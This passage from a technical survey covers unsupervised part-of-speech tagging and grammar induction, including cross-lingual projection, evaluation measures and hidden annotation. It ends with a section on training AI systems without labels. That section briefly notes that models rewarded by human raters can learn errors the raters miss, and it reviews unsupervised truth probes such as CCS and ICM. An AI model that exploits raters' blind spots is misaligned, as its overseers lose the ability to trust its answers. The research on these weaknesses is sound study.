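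The rules take little work to write. They gave 71.9% on English, between the 56% that Smith's DMV reached with counts from five annotated sentences and the 81.1% it reached with counts from 531, and the same rules were then used for five other languages with no further work. Counting sentences may even understate the work saved, since Druck and colleagues cite Ryan McDonald's point that much of the work on a treebank goes into the first 100 sentences, when the annotators have to be trained and the guidelines worked out. But a rule-writer who follows an existing treebank's guidelines also benefits from that early work.

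The rules are also less universal than their name suggests. Naseem and colleagues tested six languages, all Indo-European. In Martínez Alonso and colleagues' wider sample, the parser attached 84% of determiners correctly on average but only 32% in Basque. On Tamil it scored 34.2%, seven points below a simpler baseline that used the same rules.

All of these parsers also depend on part-of-speech tags. Martínez Alonso and colleagues tested this by replacing the hand-annotated tags with those of a trained tagger, which lowered average accuracy only from 57.5% to 55.3%. Accuracy fell to 29.9% when they removed nearly all the information in the tags by labelling the 100 most frequent words as function words and the rest as content words. A short list of rules can thus replace a small treebank of parse trees, but only if the parser is given tags that identify the nouns and verbs.

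## Repairs by translated text and agreement between languages

For a language without annotated text, a translation can provide the tags that a rule-guided parser needs. English taggers and parsers are accurate, and some texts, for example the proceedings of the European Parliament, exist in English and many other languages. Projection annotates the English text automatically and copies the tags or links to its translation. Another approach uses no annotation in either language and trains models of the two languages to agree.

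### Copying tags and links through word alignments

Projection starts with word alignment, in which a program works out which words in a pair of sentences translate each other. If an English head and its dependent are both aligned with words in the other sentence, the program copies the link between them to those words.

In *Inducing Multilingual Text Analysis Tools via Robust Projection across Aligned Corpora*, Yarowsky, Ngai and Wicentowski built taggers and other tools for French, Chinese, Czech and Spanish this way. They found copied annotation noisy even with the best possible alignments, so they developed training methods that tolerate noise. Hwa, Resnik and colleagues (2005) had the same difficulty with dependency trees in *Bootstrapping parsers via syntactic projection across parallel texts*. Even with English trees and alignments made by hand, direct copying did not produce a reasonable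 parser. After they added one or two dozen correction rules for each language, accuracy reached 72.1% for Spanish and 53.9% for Chinese.

A correct alignment can still produce wrong annotation. *Dependency Grammar Induction via Bitext Projection Constraints* (Ganchev, Gillenwater and Taskar, 2009) gives the example of the English verb "bike", which French can express as "aller en vélo" ("go by bike"). A program would align "bike" with the noun "vélo", which is reasonable for translation. The table shows what happens to the links when "They bike to work" becomes "Ils vont au travail en vélo".

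| English link | Copied French link | Correct French link |
|---|---|---|
| ROOT → bike | ROOT → vélo | en → vélo |
| bike → They | vélo → Ils | vont → Ils |
| bike → to | vélo → au | vont → au |
| to → work | au → travail | au → travail |
| – | – | ROOT → vont |
| – | – | vont → en |

Only one of the four copied links is right. The copied tag also makes "vélo" a verb, while "vont" and "en" get no tag because no English word aligns with them.

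Ganchev and colleagues therefore discard alignments between nouns and verbs, which would remove the three wrong links here. They also keep only sentences whose English root is a verb aligned with another verb. These filters require part-of-speech tags in the target language. They took the Spanish tags from an existing program, but for Bulgarian they trained a tagger on a hand-annotated treebank.

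### Keeping most of the copied links

Some errors remain, and many words have no copied link. Ganchev and colleagues found that 72% of the copied links in Bulgarian and 64% in Spanish matched the output of parsers for those languages. Both languages had only about one copied link for every two words.

They handled this with a posterior constraint, the same method used in the work on sparsity and universal rules. In each sentence, the model's predicted parses must include at least 90% of the copied links on average, but training determines which links get low probability. They chose the 90% threshold without annotated trees, by training on one part of the translated text and checking how many copied links the parser reproduced in the other.

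For the DMV on short Bulgarian sentences, most of the gain over unsupervised training came from the copied links. Unsupervised training reached 47.6% at best, and small changes to the starting point or the training sentences altered the result drastically. Training on full trees made by randomly completing the copied links gave 66.5%, while the 90% constraint gave 67.8%. The constraint also made EM stable enough to learn when all parameters started equal.

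The constraint helped more in a parser that does not model the probability of the sentence, where it raised accuracy from 63.8% to 66.9%. Adding two rules about Bulgarian raised accuracy by over ten more points, to 77.5%. One rule covers the particle "da", which the Bulgarian treebank treats as the head of the verb after it, a convention with no counterpart in the English annotation. The parser had been about as accurate as one trained on 10 annotated sentences, and the rules raised it to the level of one trained on 60 to 70. Much of the apparent error in projection therefore came from differences in annotation conventions.

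### A tag dictionary from translated text

Das and Petrov (2011), in *Unsupervised Part-of-Speech Tagging with Bilingual Graph-Based Projections*, used projection to build a tag dictionary and then trained a tagger by maximizing likelihood. They tagged the English side automatically, then transferred each English word's tags to three-word sequences in the other language whose middle word aligned with that word.

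Many words have no reliable alignment, so a second step spreads tags between sequences that occur in similar contexts. In their Italian text, "fidanzato" ("fiancé") has no reliable English partner. But "suo fidanzato ," resembles "suo carattere ,", whose middle word aligns with the noun "character". The program repeatedly updates the tag probabilities q of each unaligned sequence i from those of its neighbors j:

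q_i(tag) = [ Σ over j of w_ij × q_j(tag) + ν / 12 ] / [ Σ over j of w_ij + ν ]

Here w_ij measures the similarity of the two sequences, and 12 is the number of tags. The constant ν is tiny, so each sequence's tag probabilities are essentially the weighted average of its neighbors'. After ten rounds, a word's allowed tags in the dictionary are those with an average probability of at least 20% across its sequences.

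The table gives average accuracy over eight European languages. The "HMM with features" is the model by Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues that uses spelling.

| Tagger | Source of the dictionary | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| HMM trained by EM | none | 66.7% |
| HMM with features | none | 73.0% |
| HMM with features | aligned words | 81.3% |
| HMM with features | aligned words and similar contexts | 83.4% |
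| HMM with features | treebank | 93.7% |
| Supervised HMM | – | 96.6% |

The four middle rows use the same model and training objective, so the dictionary explains the differences between them. The projected dictionaries probably help more than it appears, because the two taggers without a dictionary received lenient many-to-1 scores. Most of the remaining gap to the supervised tagger comes from faults in the projected dictionary. With a treebank dictionary, likelihood training gets within three points of the supervised tagger, though such a dictionary is unrealistically good.

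Training a tagger directly on copied tags gave 78.8%, so it was better to use the copied tags only to limit each word's options and to learn from the raw text how to choose among them.

### Transferring a parser without translations

McDonald, Petrov and Hall (2011), in *Multi-Source Transfer of Delexicalized Dependency Parsers*, trained an English parser that takes only part-of-speech tags as input. Its accuracy on English was 82.5%, compared with 89.3% for a parser that also uses the words. Because they used the same 12 tags for every language, they could apply the English parser directly to Danish or Greek.

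They also used translated text to adapt the transferred parser. The program lists several candidate trees for each foreign sentence and trains the parser towards the one whose links best match the English tree. The table gives average accuracy in eight languages for sentences of all lengths. The projected tags come from Das and Petrov's tagger, so the last column uses no annotation in the target language.

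| Parser | Hand-annotated tags | Projected tags |
|---|---|---|
| DMV | 33.2% | 25.3% |
| Trained on English | 57.0% | 55.0% |
| Trained on English, then adapted | 60.4% | 57.6% |
| Trained on eight other languages | 61.1% | 56.1% |
| Trained on eight other languages, then adapted | 63.8% | 59.3% |

The English parser beats the DMV by 24 points even without translated text, and adapting it adds only about three more. It also beats Naseem and colleagues' model, which is guided by universal rules, averaging 66.6% against 57.4% on sentences of up to ten words with the same tags.

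The eight languages are all Indo-European, which favors transfer. In preliminary tests, the English parser beat the DMV on Arabic (32.1% against 28.7%) and Chinese (53.8% against 41.8%), but not on Japanese (32.2% against 34.6%). Annotation conventions also affect accuracy. On short Spanish sentences, switching to a different version of the English training trees lowered accuracy from 69.3% to 58.0%.

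Multilingual language models have since largely replaced shared tags as the link between languages. These networks learn to predict words in many languages at once, and in doing so learn to represent words with similar uses in similar ways. A parser built on such a network still learns from human-annotated treebanks, but after training on some languages it can parse others, usually best when they are closely related.

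### Learning from two unannotated languages

A translation can also help when neither language has annotated text. The English word "can" may be an auxiliary, a noun or a main verb, but Serbian has a different word for each. English articles, on the other hand, are a strong clue to the next word's tag, and Serbian has no articles. Snyder, Naseem and colleagues, in *Unsupervised Multilingual Learning for POS Tagging*, used such differences by joining the HMMs of two languages. Wherever two words align, the model draws their tags x and y together:

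P(x, y | x′, y′) ∝ φ(x | x′) × φ′(y | y′) × ω(x, y)

The first two factors are the ordinary transition probabilities from the previous tags x′ and y′. The third, ω, measures how well the two tags go together.

Suppose "I love fish" is paired with "J'adore les poissons". The English model alone gives "fish" equal probability of being a noun or a verb, while "poissons" can only be a noun. If ω is 0.40 for two nouns and 0.05 for a verb paired with a noun, the probability that "fish" is a noun rises from 50% to 89%. The model has to learn ω from the text along with its other parameters. A tag dictionary makes this easier because some aligned words have only one possible tag each.

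Snyder and colleagues trained on George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* in English, Bulgarian, Serbian and Slovene, and tested each language separately. With a full dictionary, every pairing improved tagging accuracy in both languages, by 0.3 to 7.7 points. Slovene gained most from Serbian, a close relative, rising from 87.4% to 95.1%, but Bulgarian gained more from English than from either of the other Slavic languages.

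To explain this, they measured how uncertain a word's tag remains once the tag of its counterpart in the partner language is known. For each Slavic language, the partner language that left the least uncertainty helped most, and the one that left the most uncertainty helped least. English did not follow this pattern, but its gains were all small. This measure requires known tags, so it can't be used to choose a partner for an unannotated language.

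Snyder, Naseem and colleagues, in *Adding More Languages Improves Unsupervised Multilingual Part-of-Speech Tagging*, avoided the choice by training on eight languages at once. With full dictionaries, average accuracy rose from 91% to 95%, compared with 97.4% for supervised taggers, but accuracy on English fell from 95.8% to 95.0%.

A translation can resolve a parsing ambiguity that tags alone cannot. In "I saw the student from MIT", the phrase "from MIT" could attach to the noun or the verb. The Urdu translation has the word order "I MIT of student saw", where "MIT of" can only attach to "student". *Unsupervised Multilingual Grammar Induction*, by Snyder, Naseem and Barzilay, extended Klein and Manning's constituent-context model to build trees for both languages together. The model can match phrases between the two trees but does not have to, so each language can keep its own structure.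 Trained on English paired with Korean, Urdu or Chinese, it improved F1 by an average of 8.8 points over the single-language model.

### Two word aligners that check each other

Liang, Taskar and Klein (2006), in *Alignment by Agreement*, applied agreement to word alignment, the step on which projection depends. They trained two HMMs on 1.1 million pairs of English and French sentences. In one, each French word chooses an English word as its source, and in the other, each English word chooses a French one. If z is an alignment of the sentence pair x, training tries to maximize

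log p₁(x) + log p₂(x) + log Σ over z of p₁(z | x) × p₂(z | x)

The first two terms are the usual likelihoods. The sum in the third term is the probability that the two models would choose the same alignment if each drew one at random. The exact E-step would take too long to compute, so Liang and colleagues multiply the two models' probabilities for each pair of words separately. This approximation is not guaranteed to increase the objective.

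| Training | English to French | French to English | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 11.2% | 11.5% | 7.2% |
| Joint | 6.1% | 6.6% | 4.9% |

The figures are alignment error rates, so lower is better. Combining separately trained models removes many errors, but training them together removes more. Joint training also makes the initial parameter values less important. A single HMM that started from uniform translation probabilities ended with an error rate above 50%, while two HMMs trained together, which also started that way, reached 5.7% on the development sentences.

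The two models help each other because they make different mistakes. In one sentence pair, the rare word "cojo" appears in both languages. The model that picks an English source for each French word wrongly links several French words to the English "cojo", while the model for the other direction wrongly links several English words to the French "cojo". These mistakes have the same cause but involve different pairs of words, so each model gives a low probability to the other's wrong links.

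Suppose a sentence has only two possible alignments, one right and one wrong. If one model gives the right alignment 40% and the other gives it 90%, the products are 0.36 for the right alignment and 0.06 for the wrong one, so the right one gets 86% after normalizing. If both models give it 40%, the products are 0.16 and 0.36, and the right alignment gets only 31%, so agreement makes the models' shared mistake worse.

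The errors that remained after joint training fit this explanation. Both HMMs are biased toward similar word order in the two languages, so they still aligned some words wrongly. Agreement can also remove correct links. Neither model allows a word to have more than one source, so together they mostly allow only one-to-one alignments.

Agreement between languages would only partly correct the DMV's preference for wrong trees. For "the white house", five wrong trees can reach probability 1, while the intended tree can reach only 1/16. If the French "la maison blanche" must have the same links between corresponding words, two of the wrong trees are ruled out because the noun is in the middle and their links would cross. The French word order also limits a third to 1/16. But the other two, both with the determiner as the head, can still reach 1 in both languages. The intended tree can reach 1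 in French but is still limited to 1/16 in English. German "das weiße Haus" has the same word order as English, so it would eliminate none of the five.

### Transferred labels compared with agreement

McDonald and colleagues' results allow a fairly direct comparison for parsing. They include scores for a system by Berg-Kirkpatrick and Klein that trains DMVs for several languages together and encourages related languages to have similar parameters. Like the agreement methods, this system uses no annotated trees, but it doesn't need translations. The table gives accuracy on sentences of up to ten words.

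| Language | DMVs trained together | Transferred English parser |
|---|---|---|
| Danish | 41.6% | 53.2% |
| Dutch | 45.1% | 67.6% |
| Portuguese | 63.0% | 77.9% |
| Spanish | 58.4% | 58.0% |

The transferred parser scores much higher in three languages and about the same in Spanish. Annotated trees from another language therefore seem to help more than sharing information between unannotated languages.

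For tagging, the comparison is less direct because Snyder and colleagues always gave their models a dictionary. When they reduced it to the 100 most frequent words, pairing languages raised accuracy by 1 to 16 points, but the best result for each language still ranged from only 57% to 71%. Das and Petrov averaged 83.4% with no dictionary for the target language, although they used different languages and texts. Agreement between languages came closest to supervised accuracy when full dictionaries had already ruled out most wrong tags.

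## How far the verdict depends on the annotation and the accuracy measure

Every accuracy figure so far measures agreement with human annotators, who often had to choose between several defensible analyses. A low score could therefore mean that EM found a different but defensible analysis. Researchers who audited the scores found that this was partly true. They also found that many systems described as unsupervised had used annotated text at some stage, which inflated their scores.

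### Three taggers in three orders

When a tagger has no dictionary, its score depends on how one matches its states to tags. Variation of information (VI) avoids the matching by adding up two uncertainties, in bits per word:

VI = H(T | Y) + H(Y | T)

H(T | Y) is the uncertainty about a word's tag T that remains after we know its state Y, and H(Y | T) is the uncertainty about its state after we know its tag. Lower values are better, and when both are zero, the states and the tags divide the words in the same way.

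Suppose a text has eight nouns and eight verbs, and three taggers sort them into up to four states:

| Tagger | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | Many-to-1 | 1-to-1 | VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 nouns | 4 nouns | 4 verbs | 4 verbs | 100% | 50% | 1.00 |
| B | 8 nouns, 1 verb | 7 verbs | – | – | 94% | 94% | 0.55 |
| C | 7 nouns, 1 verb | 1 noun, 7 verbs | – | – | 88% | 88% | 1.09 |

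Tagger A never mixes nouns with verbs, but it splits both categories in two. It comes first on many-to-1 accuracy, last on 1-to-1 accuracy and second on VI. The ranking also changes with the measure on real text. In Johnson's experiments, EM beat variational Bayes on many-to-1 accuracy but did worse on 1-to-1 accuracy and on VI (4.46 against 4.28).

Christodoulopoulos, Goldwater and Steedman (2010), in *Two Decades of Unsupervised POS induction*, measured how each score changes with the number of classes. They ran Brown and colleagues' 1992 clustering method on the *Wall Street Journal* text, which is annotated with 45 tags. Many-to-1 accuracy rose to almost 85% with 200 classes. But 1-to-1 accuracy and VI were best with 25 to 30 classes, so some of Johnson's gain from cutting his HMM from 50 states to 25 may come from the measures themselves.

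VI has a stranger flaw. Putting every word of the corpus in a single class gives a VI of 4.33, slightly better than Johnson's EM, although the many-to-1 accuracy of such a tagger is only 14%. Christodoulopoulos and colleagues therefore recommend V-measure, which divides each uncertainty by the most it could be:

h = 1 − H(T | Y) / H(T)  and  c = 1 − H(Y | T) / H(Y)

V = 2hc / (h + c)

A single class now scores zero. Taggers A, B and C score 67%, 72% and 46%.

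### Old taggers retested

Christodoulopoulos and colleagues compared seven systems on the same text. Six used 45 classes, and the seventh determined its own number. The 1992 method took about ten minutes and, on every measure reported, beat three much newer HMMs: Goldwater and Griffiths' Bayesian model, Johnson's variational version, and Graça and colleagues' model with a penalty on tags per word.

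Only two systems did better, and both use spelling. Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues' HMM with features scored higher than Alexander Clark's tagger on many-to-1 accuracy (73.9% against 71.2%), while Clark's tagger was slightly ahead on 1-to-1 accuracy (53.8% against 53.3%). On translations of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* into several languages, Clark's tagger was clearly the best.

The 1992 method also maximizes likelihood, but unlike an ordinary HMM, it allows each word only one class. Its good results suggest that maximizing likelihood does less harm when the model cannot assign many tags to the same word.

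The choice of tagset also affects the scores. When Christodoulopoulos and colleagues merged the treebank's 17 tags into 13, scores fell because the systems had separated categories, such as types of punctuation, that the smaller tagset combines.

Christodoulopoulos and colleagues also tried a measure that needs no annotation. It collects the words that occur in the same frame, such as "the … ball", and checks whether a tagger puts them in the same class. A supervised tagger that agreed with the treebank on 98% of words scored lower on this measure than the 1992 classes. They explain that whether one word can replace another depends partly on meaning, which the treebank's tags leave out. The induced classes may be better for someone who wants classes of interchangeable words.

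### Better tags and better grammars

Another way to judge tags is by their use. Headden, McClosky and Charniak (2008), in *Evaluating Unsupervised Part-of-Speech Tagging for Grammar Induction*, tagged the same newspaper text with several unsupervised taggers, ten runs for each setting, and trained Klein and Manning's grammar models on the results. Three sets of tags illustrate what they found:

| Tags | Many-to-1 accuracy | F1, constituent-context model | Directed accuracy, DMV |
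|---|---|---|---|
| Treebank | 100% | 71.5 | 45.4% |
| HMM trained by EM, 50 states | 58% | 56.6 | 39.3% |
| Clark's tagger with spelling, 50 classes | 72% | 31.1 | 31.5% |

Clark's tags agree better with the treebank than EM's do, but they lead to much worse grammars.

Headden and colleagues used Kendall's τ to compare how the measures ranked all the runs. For two measures, τ is the number of pairs of runs they rank in the same order minus the number they rank in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Between the tagging measures and the grammar scores, τ was never above 0.29 and was sometimes negative.

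The result was different for a supervised parser trained on the treebank's trees with induced tags replacing the originals. Its F1 correlated with many-to-1 accuracy (τ = 0.83) and 1-to-1 accuracy (τ = 0.62), but only weakly with VI (τ = 0.25). Agreement with the treebank's tags therefore measures something that helps with parsing, but only a parser trained on trees could use it.

The grammar models did well with the treebank's own tags, so Headden and colleagues argue that these tags must have some useful property that the tagging measures miss. This is their reply to the objection that the weak correlations come from the grammar models, which are trained with EM and can get stuck at a local optimum. But automatically induced word classes can give better dependency grammars than the hand-annotated tags, as Spitkovsky, Alshawi and colleagues found in *Unsupervised Dependency Parsing without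 Gold Part-of-Speech Tags* (2011).

### Disputed heads

Dependency scores have a problem of their own, because linguists disagree about which word is the head in several common constructions. Schwartz, Abend and colleagues (2011), in *Neutralizing Linguistically Problematic Annotations in Unsupervised Dependency Parsing Evaluation*, list five:

- In "in the house", the head may be the preposition, the noun or the determiner.
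- In "can eat", it may be the modal or the verb.
- In "to eat", it may be "to" or the verb.
- In "John Doe", it may be either name.
- In "John and Mary", it may be any of the three words, or none.

In the Penn Treebank, 42.9% of the words belong to at least one such construction. The treebank contains phrase-structure trees, which researchers convert to dependencies using one of three sets of rules. Two of these sets give different heads to 14.4% of the words in the standard test section.

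Schwartz and colleagues took three trained parsers: the DMV, an extension of it by Cohen and Smith, and the DMV that Spitkovsky and colleagues had trained in 2010 by starting with short sentences. For each, they found the most frequent local errors and set at most 18 of the model's several thousand parameters to extreme values, so that the parser would reverse those links. This raised accuracy on sentences of all lengths by 9.3 to 14.7 points, which would normally count as major progress.

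Undirected accuracy still penalizes part of a reversal. Suppose the annotation of "I want to eat" makes "eat" depend on "want" and "to" depend on "eat", while the parser makes "to" depend on "want" and "eat" depend on "to". Both link "to" and "eat", and the measure ignores the direction of the link, so "eat" counts as correct. The parser also links "to" to "want", which the annotation does not, so "to" counts as an error.

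Schwartz and colleagues' measure, Neutral Edge Direction (NED), accepts a word's predicted head if it is the word's annotated head, one of its annotated dependents, or the head of its annotated head. "Want" is the head of the head of "to", so both words now count as correct. The table gives scores before and after the parameter changes.

| Parser | Directed accuracy | Undirected accuracy | NED |
|---|---|---|---|
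| DMV | 34.6 → 43.9 | 52.9 → 54.2 | 66.6 → 63.0 |
| Cohen and Smith's extension | 39.9 → 54.6 | 49.2 → 56.9 | 62.6 → 66.8 |
| DMV, short sentences first | 41.6 → 54.3 | 55.9 → 59.4 | 67.8 → 66.8 |

By the neutral measure, the changes make two of the three parsers slightly worse.

How the methods compare also depends on the accuracy measure. Gillenwater and colleagues' sparsity penalty beats the plain DMV by 10.4 points of directed accuracy on sentences of all lengths but trails it by 1.5 points on NED. This fits their finding that the penalty often worked by making the noun the head of its determiner. Hard EM stays ahead of the DMV on both measures, though its lead falls from 11.5 points on directed accuracy to 4.2 on NED. Of the eight parsers that Schwartz and colleagues compared, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues' DMV with features ranks second on directed accuracy and last on NED.

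NED is sometimes too lenient and sometimes too strict. It accepts a parse that makes "big" the head of "house", which hardly any linguist would defend, but still counts an error when two legitimate analyses of "John and Mary" differ. For these reasons, Schwartz and colleagues recommend reporting NED alongside directed accuracy.

### Annotation behind unsupervised scores

Measures and conventions can make a learner look worse than it is. Annotated text used along the way has the opposite effect.

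The tag dictionary is the oldest example. When annotators tagged the programme title "The People Next Door", they marked every word as a proper noun, so a dictionary built from the treebank lists "The" as a possible proper noun. Banko and Moore removed such rare tags by using frequencies from the annotated text, and they acknowledge that this depends on a form of supervision. Removing the tags raised the accuracy of Brill's unsupervised tagger from 77.2% to 95.9%. They learned from Brill that his earlier experiments had also limited the dictionary, which the published reports did not spell out. A learner with a cleaned dictionary already has much of the information it needs, since giving each word its most frequent tag, regardless of context, scores 92.2% on the same test text.

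Hand-annotated tags help parsers in the same way. Headden and colleagues note that the F1 of Klein and Manning's constituent-context model fell from 71.1 to 63.2 when it was given induced tags instead of the treebank's.

Researchers have also used annotated trees to choose settings and to decide when to stop training. Shi, Livescu and Gimpel measured how much this helps four neural parsers, and how well a supervised parser performed when trained on the same trees, in *On the Role of Supervision in Unsupervised Constituency Parsing* (2020). When they used no trees, they chose settings by perplexity or a similar training measure. The table gives F1 on the *Wall Street Journal*.

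| Annotated trees | PRPN | DIORA | Compound PCFG | ON | Supervised parser | Supervised parser, extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 46.6 | 39.2 | 39.0 | – | – |
| 15 | 44.6 | 47.7 | 39.2 | 51.5 | 42.1 | 53.4 |
| 55 | 44.7 | 47.6 | 39.2 | 51.1 | 55.5 | 61.2 |
| 1,700 | 44.9 | 48.0 | 39.2 | 52.0 | 81.2 | 85.1 |

ON gains 12.5 points with 15 annotated trees, another case where likelihood was a poor guide for choosing between models. PRPN gains 2.2 points, DIORA 1.1 and the compound PCFG nothing. The supervised parser overtakes all four once it has 55 trees. An extended version of that parser is already ahead with 15. It creates new sentences by swapping phrases between annotated ones, then retrains on its own parses of raw text.

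These results also depend on details of the experimental setup. The compound PCFG did much worse here than in Kim and colleagues' experiments, and Shi and colleagues attribute this to their larger vocabulary. They kept all 35,000 different words, while Kim and colleagues replaced all but the 10,000 most frequent with a single symbol.

The comparison also does not show that raw text is useless. *Self-Training for Unsupervised Parsing with PRPN* (Mohananey, Kann and Bowman, 2020) extended PRPN to learn from raw text and annotated trees together. With 50 to 150 trees, the extended model beat a supervised parser trained only on the trees, but it fell slightly behind with more trees.

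### A parser that leans to the right

A parsing procedure can also contain knowledge of English without any annotation. PRPN and ON, for example, are language models with no grammar. To get a tree from one, researchers give each word a score, split the sentence just before the highest-scoring word, and then split each part the same way.

Dyer, Melis and Blunsom (2019), in *A Critical Analysis of Biased Parsers in Unsupervised Parsing*, showed that this procedure cannot build some trees, such as ((some trees) ((grow branches) leftwards)). The first split separates the subject from the rest only if "grow" has the highest score. "Grow" then also has the highest score in "grow branches leftwards", so the next split separates it from "branches". The procedure can build all but one of the 14 binary trees for a five-word sentence, but the share it can build shrinks towards zero as sentences get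 longer.

The trees it does build tend to branch right, as English does. On sentences of up to ten words, random scores give an expected F1 of 37.5. Choosing among all binary trees with equal probability gives 33.7, and the mirror image of the procedure, which splits just after the highest-scoring word, gives 31.6.

Dyer and colleagues also took scores from a neural language model with no special mechanism for structure. The usual procedure gave an F1 of 60.1 and its mirror image gave 46.3. This gap is more than twice as large as the one with random scores, so the bias alone may not explain it. The model's scores may mark the start of a phrase better than its end. Even the lower figure is well above chance, so the model had learned something about phrases, though less than the higher figure suggests.

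Other parsers have their own biases. *Structural Optimization Ambiguity and Simplicity Bias in Unsupervised Neural Grammar Induction* (2024) reports that the outputs of different types of parser agree less than the outputs of different runs of one type, and proposes combining different types so that their biases partly cancel.

The right-branching baseline's score also depends on the evaluation. The baseline scores 39.5 in Kim and colleagues' evaluation but 16.5 in the one Mohananey and colleagues use, which first converts the treebank's trees to binary ones. Random trees score higher, at 21.4, in that second evaluation. Other differences between the evaluations, such as how they treat punctuation, may contribute to the baseline's lower score.

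### How much of the divergence survives

None of these problems can explain why accuracy falls within a single run. Merialdo's taggers and the models that Liang and Klein initialized with treebank counts were scored against the same annotation, with the same measure, before and after training. Their states had tag names from the start, so nobody had to match states to tags afterwards. As the likelihood rose, their analyses agreed less with the treebank's.

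In some places EM moved to another annotation convention, as when it retagged nouns that modify other nouns as adjectives. Judging its other changes requires evidence besides agreement with a treebank, and linguists have tests that provide it. Johnson remarks that likelihood is not one of these tests, so there was little reason to expect EM's output to pass them.

Some of the learned structure is wrong under any annotation. In Pereira and Schabes' sentence about transportation "from SFO to San Francisco", one can replace "San Francisco" with "it". But the grammar trained on raw text grouped "to" with "San", and replacing those two words gives the ungrammatical "from SFO it Francisco". Similarly, no tagging convention would treat the article "a" as a list-item label, as Wang and Schuurmans' tagger did, or put "#" and "Chapter" in one category.

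For "the old house", the DMV can make five wrong trees more probable than the intended one. Only one of the five gets a perfect score under the neutral measure, NED. That tree makes the determiner the head of the noun and the noun the head of the adjective. The Turin University Treebank also makes determiners the heads of nouns. Each of the other four trees links the determiner directly to the adjective, which NED counts as an error.

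Nobody has published NED scores for the DMV's drift away from treebank counts, so it is unclear how much of that loss in accuracy consists of reversed links. Schwartz and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate for the DMV trained in the usual way. On sentences of all lengths, it gives 65.4% of words the wrong head by directed accuracy and 33.4% by NED, so about half of its apparent errors could be differences of convention. The two human-designed sets of conversion rules differ on only 4.7% of words by NED.

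Johnson's EM got 38% of the words wrong even by many-to-1 accuracy, the lenient measure for tagging, compared with about 2% for a supervised tagger on the same corpus.

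## What the case shows about training AI systems without labels

Researchers in grammar induction could check their results against a treebank, but there may be no reliable labels for AI systems more capable than their human supervisors. Training a model to imitate human writing can teach it common misconceptions, and rewarding answers that people rate highly can teach it errors that the raters miss. Some researchers have therefore tried to train language models, or extract information from them, using only the consistency or confidence of the models' answers. Like unsupervised tagging, these methods optimize a quantity that needs no labels and rely on this to produce correct answers too.

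### Hidden variables in mis-specified models

Steinhardt (2017) explains in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* how a model can predict data well and still get a hidden variable wrong. Many models use hidden variables to account for observed data, such as the preferences behind a purchase. The error can occur when the model is mis-specified, meaning that no setting of its parameters matches the true distribution of the data.

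He gives the example of a model that infers from purchases how much people value different drinks. Suppose people prefer cold drinks on warm days, but the data do not include the temperature. The best-fitting model may attribute the preference to another recorded variable that varies with temperature. It may also move the drinks' values closer together, so that chance explains more of the choices. The hidden variable labelled "utility" may therefore not match the buyer's actual utility. Unlike overfitting, this error can persist with unlimited data.

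Similarly, the DMV's most probable parse of "the old house" has links that no longer match what linguists mean by a head.

Steinhardt proposes trusting a hidden variable only if it also leads to good predictions in situations unlike the training data. The constituency tests that Cao and colleagues automated are similar, because correctly identifying a phrase should let one predict which altered versions of a sentence remain grammatical. Steinhardt concedes that it is unclear how to train a model this way when the data does not include those other situations.

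### Truth and other consistent features

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) looked inside language models for a hidden variable that tracks whether a statement is true. Steinhardt was a co-author, as was Dan Klein, who also co-wrote the DMV paper. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It records the model's activations, the numbers the network computes internally, for each statement. It then subtracts the average "Yes" activations from those of each "Yes" statement, and does the same for "No", so that the last word is no longer the main difference between the two groups.

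A small classifier, called a probe, converts the activations into probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that the two statements are true. Training minimizes

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second term penalizes setting both near 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. In one model, adding wrongly answered questions to the prompt before the real one lowered the accuracy of the model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS stayed above 82%. The loss doesn't determine which of the probe's two outputs means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities and kept the higher score, much as researchers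 match an HMM's numbered states to tags.

They argued that few features other than truth would be consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes/no property of a question is equally consistent. For example, a probe can set p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for questions that mention an animal, and the reverse for all others. Its loss is 0² + 0² = 0 on every question, the lowest possible, although it answers "Yes" to every question that mentions an animal.

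In Liang and Klein's classification of errors, this is an identifiability error, an exact tie between right and wrong solutions. The proof does not show that training will find the wrong ones, or even that a simple probe can compute them from the activations. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. They appended "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about movie reviews. CCS's accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative fell to chance (50%), and many of its 50 runs identified the added word perfectly instead.

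In a more realistic version, each prompt included a statement such as "Alice thinks it is positive", again chosen at random. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. A probe trained with labels still worked well, so the activations did contain that information. Farquhar and colleagues note that the unsupervised probes may have detected only whether Alice's word matched the label at the end of the prompt.

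In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found similar failures with a wider range of methods. In one task, the methods had to choose which of two solutions to a math problem was correct. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one solution, chosen at random, most methods lost over 10 points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution mostly lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. On statements from a fact-checking website, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched political leaning better than factual accuracy, even when the prompt asked about accuracy.

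### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had more success with a method that labels a whole dataset together. For examples x and labels y, their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), looks for labels with a high value of

Σ over examples i of log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples)

where P is the probability from a pretrained language model. The labels score well if the model can predict each one from the rest.

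The search starts with about eight random labels. It repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and resolves any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score improves, and occasionally even if it doesn't, though this becomes rarer as the search goes on. Wen and colleagues then trained models on the finished labels. The table gives the models' accuracy, with CCS for comparison.

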